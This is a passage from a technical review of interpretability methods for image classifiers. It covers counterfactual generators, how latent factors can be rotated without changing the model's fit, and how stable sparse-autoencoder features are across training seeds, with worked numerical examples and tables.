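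DiDAE describes an image by the internal features of a large pretrained network and divides them into separate directions. It approximates the classifier by a linear score $w^\top z$ and reverses that score along one direction $v_k$:

$$z' = z - \frac{2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v_k}\, v_k$$

The formula gives a counterfactual for almost any direction, even one the classifier hardly uses. With $w = (2, 0.1)$ and $z = (1, 0)$, reversing the score takes a step of 2 along the first direction and 40 along the second. A step of 40 may lead far outside the range of real images, so the step size matters as much as the resulting picture. Bender and Morik suspect that such steps caused some of DiDAE's failures.

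They also used the counterfactuals to repair the classifiers. If an edit changed the shortcut but not the true feature, they added the edited image to the training data with its original label. Average accuracy over the four combinations of label and shortcut rose from 51.1% to 91.9% for squares and from 74.3% to 78.3% for faces. The improvement for squares is good evidence that the counterfactuals had exposed the shortcut.

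Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, found single directions in the latent space of a diffusion autoencoder that change a classifier's decision across a whole dataset. They combine these global explanations with integrated gradients in the latent space to produce attribution maps for single images. *MaskDiME* (2026) starts with a map instead, using the classifier's gradients to choose which regions the diffusion model may edit. Its counterfactuals may therefore leave out regions that the gradients miss.

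Oueslati and colleagues, like Haselhoff and colleagues, build a classifier into the generator. Their diffusion model predicts a set of concepts and derives the class from them, and a user can switch a concept on or off and regenerate the image. On face photographs, the model changed the decision at least as often as earlier methods, with smaller visible edits. But people have to choose and label the concepts beforehand, so the model is less suited to finding a shortcut that nobody suspects. It also doesn't explain a classifier already in use.

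### Missing cues and mixed factors

A generator cannot reveal a cue it never learned to draw, as the retinal photographs showed. StylEx penalizes differences in the classifier's output, which makes such gaps less likely, but the generator might avoid the penalty by adding an invisible adversarial pattern instead of drawing the cue. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their audit reveals little about features that are rare in the images, such as adhesive patches. Their dermatologists could also have overlooked patterns that have no medical name.

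One factor may also change several things at once. The dermatology GANs often darkened the background skin in malignant versions, and the images don't show whether this represents a darker skin tone or dimmer lighting. The difference matters because a classifier that depends on skin tone would affect patients very differently from one that depends on lighting. In the squares task, two of DiDAE's directions each mixed horizontal and vertical position. Bender and Morik note that diagonal axes describe position just as well as horizontal and vertical ones, so the data give no reason to prefer either pair.

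Kori, Glocker and Toni (2022), in *GLANCE*, raise a more general objection. They argue that a generator trained from scratch gives explanations that are more faithful to the dataset than to the classifier. The linear model used by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues shows how the two become mixed. If the generator reproduces the covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$ of the pixels exactly, the best causal factor for a classifier with weights $a$ changes the image in proportion to

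$$\Sigma_x a$$

The weights are a fact about the classifier, and the covariance is a fact about the data. In the suppressor example, $x_1 = s + d$, $x_2 = d$, and the classifier computes $x_1 - x_2$, so $a = (1, -1)$. If the signal $s$ has variance 1 and the lighting $d$ has variance 4, then

$$\Sigma_x a = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

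The causal factor changes only pixel 1, although the classifier uses both pixels. If the two pixels varied independently with equal variance, the factor for the same classifier would be proportional to (1, −1). O'Shaughnessy and colleagues accept that the factor depends on the dataset, and say that the explanation shows what matters to the classifier in the data used to train the explainer. A hospital that wants to know what will influence a classifier's answers for its own patients should therefore train the explainer on its own images. The factor (1, 0) would mislead an engineer who wants to know every pixel that the classifier responds to.

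Kori and colleagues address their objection by having the generator reconstruct images from the classifier's internal features, so it receives only information the classifier has kept. This removes only some of the irrelevant variation, because a network can encode an attribute without using it, as Achara and colleagues found for gender. A generator given such features could still reproduce gender in its images, so the analyst has to change the gender factor and check whether the classifier's output changes.

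## Whether latent factors repeat from one training run to the next

Fitting a latent-variable model twice to the same images may produce two different sets of factors, even if both models describe the images equally well. Bender and Morik encountered this problem when two of their factors mixed the horizontal and vertical position of a square. The linear model shows where this ambiguity comes from and how it affects the factor maps.

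### Rotating the factors

In the linear model $x = \mu + Wz + \text{noise}$, the factors $z$ are independent and follow standard normal distributions. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ at every pixel, the images have mean $\mu$ and covariance $WW^\top + \sigma^2 I$, so their distribution depends on $W$ only through $WW^\top$. A rotation matrix $R$ satisfies $RR^\top = I$, and therefore

$$(WR)(WR)^\top = W R R^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

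Replacing $W$ with $WR$ does not change the probability the model gives to any image. The factor values become $R^\top z$, which are also independent and standard normal.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and each of two factors changes one of them. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad WR \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.41 & -1.41 \\ 0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}$$

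Multiplying either $W$ or $WR$ by its transpose gives the same matrix, with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but each factor in the rotated model changes both pixels. The variance maps that Wöber and colleagues used for the fish would be (4, 0) and (0, 1) for the original factors and (2, 0.5) for both rotated factors. Only the sum of the two maps, (4, 1), is the same in both models.

The ambiguity also affects a classifier that uses the factors. If the lake depends only on the first original factor, a classifier that receives the rotated factors has to use both, with weights of 0.71 and −0.71. Its accuracy is the same, but ranking the factors would show two equally important ones instead of one.

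*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) defines a model as identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of the data, and describes interpreting the parameters of a non-identifiable model as futile. Collecting more photographs does not help, because identifiability is a property of the model, not of the estimation method. Principal component analysis gets a repeatable answer by requiring the columns of $W$ to be perpendicular, which selects the original model here. That requirement is only a convention, since the real causes of variation in a photograph need not change it in perpendicular directions.

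### The ambiguity in nonlinear models

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a similar result for nonlinear models. They study disentanglement, which is learning factors that each correspond to one real cause of variation, such as an object's size. They show that, for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many transformations leave the distribution of the factors unchanged while making every new factor depend on every old one.

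1. Replace each factor value by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution.
3. Rotate these normal values.
4. Reverse the first two steps.

Two uniform factors with values 0.84 and 0.50 correspond to standard normal values of 1.0 and 0. Rotating these by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and −0.71, which convert back to uniform values of 0.76 and 0.24. A generator that first undoes this transformation produces exactly the same images from the new factors, so no method can distinguish the two models from the images alone.

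Locatello and colleagues point out that real images and networks have structure, which may favour one solution. To test whether it does, they trained six kinds of VAE that modify the training objective to encourage disentanglement. One of them, the β-VAE, multiplies the KL divergence by a number β. They used six strengths of each modification, 50 random seeds and seven datasets with known factors, which comes to 12,600 models. Six metrics compared the learned factors with the true ones. One of these, the mutual information gap, is

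$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(z_{j_k}; v_k) - \max_{j \ne j_k} I(z_j; v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

where $v_k$ is a true factor, $H(v_k)$ its entropy, and $z_{j_k}$ the learned factor with the most information about it. After the 45-degree rotation the gap is zero, because both learned factors are equally informative about each true one.

On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the seed. In many cases, a run with a good seed and a poor setting scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good setting. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels, since quantities such as the reconstruction error showed no consistent relationship with the scores.

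The percentages depend on the range of strengths, and a wider range would probably have given the settings a larger share. The scores also measure agreement with the true factors rather than agreement between runs. Two runs with the same mediocre score may still have learned different factors, so the 41% does not capture all the disagreement. The images were mostly synthetic, with a few independent factors, whereas factors in real photographs are often correlated. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the metrics differ systematically in what they count as disentangled.

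### What makes the factors unique

Extra information about each image can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the analyst knows each fish's lake, and the first factor has a variance of 1 in one lake and 4 in another, while the second has a variance of 1 in both. In the first lake, the rotated factors are uncorrelated, like the original ones. In the second, their covariance matrix is

$$R^\top \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} R = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & -1.5 \\ -1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

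Requiring the factors to be uncorrelated in every lake therefore rules out the rotation, leaving only their order and signs undetermined. *Bayesian Mixed Multidimensional Scaling for Auditory Processing* (2022) uses the same principle by letting the axis weights differ between individuals. For factors that vary smoothly over time, *Sparse Linear Identifiable Multivariate Modeling* (2010) makes the solution unique by giving each factor a Gaussian process with a different covariance function.

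Labels may determine only part of the model. In O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method, the classifier's output separates the causal factors from the others, but rotating several causal factors among themselves does not change the training objective.

The relevance weights in a GP-LVM help the factors repeat between training runs if the weights differ enough. *Rotation Invariant Householder Parameterization for Bayesian PCA* (2019) notes that a kernel based only on distances gives the same likelihood after any rotation. This is no longer true when the weights are unequal. If the weights are 4 and 1 and two fish differ by 1 in the first factor only, their noise-free pixel values have the correlation of 0.14 calculated earlier. After a 45-degree rotation with the same weights, the correlation would be $e^{-1.25}$, or 0.29, so the two models make different predictions. With weights of 1.1 and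 1.0, the two correlations are 0.58 and 0.59, and a small collection of photographs could hardly distinguish them. The standard normal prior is also necessary, because without it an analyst could rescale the factors until the weights were equal and then rotate them.

Relevance weights are more dependable for choosing the number of factors than for ranking them. In an example from *Manifold GPLVMs for discovering non-Euclidean latent structure in neural data* (2020), fitting effectively switched off one of two circular factors when the data needed only one. Ranking the remaining factors is riskier. According to *Sparsity by Default* (2026), in Gaussian process regression, where the inputs are known, data from a fixed range may determine only a ratio of the kernel's parameters and not each length scale, even if the predictions are accurate.

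Another useful constraint is sparsity, which requires most factors to be exactly zero for any given image. The rotation changes an image's factor values from (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71), so the image has two nonzero factors instead of one. *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* (Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi, 2025) combines sparsity with labels by penalising a VAE when images of the same class use different factors.

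### Separate factors that depend on the same pixels

Even a well-separated factor may be hard to recognise from a saliency map. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) mapped the pixels that determine each factor's value in the encoder of a VAE. They trained 120 VAEs on MNIST digits and 120 on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, with β set to 1, 5 or 10. For each VAE, they measured the similarity of different factors' maps by their average correlation. If disentangled factors depended on different pixels, this similarity should fall as β rises. The rank correlation between β and similarity was only −0.15 for MNIST, and it was +0.43 for dSprites, where the maps tended to become more alike as β rose.

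Crabbé and van der Schaar explain that different factors can depend on the same features of an image. For example, a bar with its left edge at $l$ and its right edge at $r$ has position $(l+r)/2$ and width $r-l$. Position and width are separate properties, but each depends equally on the two edges, so a heat map of absolute values would highlight both edges for either property.

A higher β may also have failed to separate the factors. Locatello and colleagues found that raising β generally made the encoder's mean factor values more dependent on each other, and Crabbé and van der Schaar made their maps from these mean values. Either way, an analyst who wants to name a factor should vary it and see how the generated images change, as Wöber and colleagues did.

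### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds factors in a network's internal activations instead of in pixels. Let $a$ be the list of activations at one position in a layer. The SAE computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b), \qquad \hat a = Dz + b'$$

and training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the size of the factor values $z$. A variant called TopK instead keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. An SAE usually has more factors than the layer has units, but only a few are active at any position. Each column of $D$ is the direction that one factor adds to the activations. To interpret a factor, a researcher looks at the image patches that activate it most strongly across the dataset, so the result is a global explanation.

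In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured whether these directions recur when only the SAE's random seed changes. They matched the directions from two runs one to one so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible, and used that average as the stability score. A score of 1 means the two runs found identical directions. The table gives results for 2,000 factors from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network.

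| Method | Variance of activations explained | Stability over four runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| SAE with a penalty on factor values | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| Convex matrix factorisation | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

Fel and colleagues interpret a score near 0.5 as meaning that roughly half of the factors recur and the rest are new. But an average of 0.54 would also result if every factor had turned by 57 degrees. Their own method, the archetypal SAE, builds each direction as a weighted average of cluster centres computed from the activations. The relaxed version allows small deviations from these averages and, on this evidence, combines the accuracy of an SAE with the stability of the older methods.

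Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute most of this stability to the starting point. All the archetypal runs began with the same cluster centres, so their directions were identical before training, whereas the ordinary SAEs started from different random directions. Brzozowski and Chung trained both kinds of SAE from random starts on a language model's activations. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance between each direction and its nearest counterpart in the other run was about 0.17 for ordinary SAEs and 0.35 for archetypal ones, so the archetypal method gave no advantage without the shared start.

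Brzozowski and Chung also found that the published code did not subtract the average activation before training. Directions that share a large component have high cosines even if they otherwise differ. Subtracting the mean reduced the average cosine for DINOv2's cluster centres from 0.298 to about zero.

Using the same starting point for every training run makes results repeatable, which may be all a team needs to compare them. But this repeatability provides no evidence that the factors belong to the network, because even an arbitrary starting point gives repeatable results if every run uses it.

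Stability also depends on how many factors can be active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of factors were stable when 64 could be active, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Such percentages depend on the threshold for a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a factor as paired if its cosine with some factor in the other run exceeds 0.7. If two perpendicular directions were rotated by 45 degrees in their shared plane, both would still count as paired, with a cosine of 0.707, even though each new direction mixes the two old ones equally.

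Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that unstable factors often describe a reproducible subspace, meaning that different runs recover the same space spanned by a few directions but divide it into individual factors differently. They also found that the stable factors carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction.

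### Editing a factor in a classifier

A factor that recurs may still have no effect on the classifier's output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) tested whether factors affect the output of a ConvNeXt network that sorts photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. The sparse autoencoder had 8,192 factors for a layer with 768 channels and a 7 by 7 grid of positions. Sharma chose eight recognisable factors, such as one for the struts between a biplane's wings, and the 50 patches that activated each factor most strongly.

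| Intervention | Average fall in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur a 3 by 3 block around the factor's patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3 by 3 block | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Set the factor to zero at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0% |
| Set a random factor to zero at all 49 positions | 0.000 | 0% |

A heat map of where these factors are active would do well in a deletion test, even though each factor hardly matters individually. Sharma suggests that the evidence is spread over several factors and that blurring a region affects all of them at once. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) supports this explanation, since zeroing a group of the most active factors sharply lowered another vision network's accuracy.

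Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, obtained much larger effects with a ResNet-18 trained on Imagenette. After suppression of the main factor for "church", the network recognised almost no churches, while its accuracy on the other classes hardly changed. Similar edits worked for a vision transformer and for CIFAR-100, though with more side effects on CIFAR-100. Flovik selected the factor that was most active for each class and changed the weights $w_{ij}$ from unit $j$ to class $i$ to

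$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\, 1 - \alpha\,|c_j|)$$

where $c_j$ is the factor's direction at unit $j$ and $\alpha$ the strength of the edit.

Flovik's edit can remove much more than the factor. Suppose two units both have activation 1 and their weights for a class are 3 and 1, so the score is 4. A factor with direction (1, 0) and value 0.2 contributes 0.6 to this score, and setting it to zero leaves 3.4. Flovik's edit with $\alpha = 1$ removes the first unit's entire contribution and leaves 1. The contrast between the two studies may therefore come from the strength of the edit as well as the choice of factors. Neither study repeated its edits with factors from another SAE seed.

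### The same edit with another seed

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, combined editing with retraining. Li trained five SAEs on the same layer, paired their factors by direction, and removed a factor and its partner in separate runs of the vision network. If $\delta$ is the change in the network's output after removing the factor and $\delta'$ the change after removing its partner, the error is

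$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

with sums over 500 images that Li had not used for training. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A partner that changes the output in the same direction but only half as much just passes.

In the sixth layer of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% in the eleventh layer of SigLIP, another vision network. In the eleventh layer of DINOv2, 41% passed with 6,144 factors and 70% with 3,072. None passed when Li swapped the partners at random, so chance does not explain these results. Factors with similar directions did not always have similar effects. In the sixth layer of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with high cosines failed, since two factors can add the same direction but be active in different parts of the image.

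Li's networks produce general-purpose descriptions of images rather than class scores, so the percentages may not hold for classifiers. The method would apply directly to classifiers, with the class scores as the output.

### Comparing factors with maps

Experiments on factors and on maps have varied different parts of the process.

| Experiment | What changes between runs | What stays fixed | Variation measured |
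|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with several seeds (Bansal and colleagues) | LIME's random samples | Classifier | Explainer variance |
| SAEs (Fel and colleagues, Li) | The SAE | Vision network | Explainer variance |
| Maps of 30 networks (Woerl and colleagues) | Classifier | Saliency method | Mainly retraining variance |
| VAEs (Locatello and colleagues) | The VAE | Images | Neither, as there is no classifier to explain |

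The stability of 0.54 for SAEs therefore cannot be compared with the 74% of a gradient map's squared length that came from retraining the network. A gradient map repeats exactly when the network is fixed, so in that case it is more stable than any SAE with a random start. If the network also changes, its SAE factors could be more or less repeatable than its gradient maps.

A fair experiment would train several classifiers and explain each one several times with both methods, so that the law of total variance could separate the variance between training runs from the variance between repeated explanations of one network. It would also need a common measure, such as the change in class scores, because a cosine between directions and a correlation between heat maps are on different scales. The experimenter would cover the regions that each run's saliency map ranks highest, or remove a factor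 from one network and the matching factor from another. The internal units of separately trained networks do not correspond, so the experimenter would have to match factors by how active they are on the same images instead of by their directions. The experimenter could then use Li's error $\epsilon$ to compare the resulting changes in class scores for either method.

To keep the comparison fair, the experimenter should pair factors on one set of images, test the pairs on another, and include randomly swapped partners as a control. This is needed because pairing picks the best match among thousands of factors, and maps are not selected this way. The edits should also change the score by similar amounts, since a factor that lowers it by 0.098 and a covered region that lowers it by 4.5 are not equally easy to reproduce.

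The experimenter should repeat the test with groups of factors and with larger image regions. If single factors fail but the group passes, the runs differ only in how they divide a shared subspace, as in the 45-degree rotation. Likewise, if maps differ in their pixels but covering the larger regions they highlight has the same effect, they differ only in fine detail.
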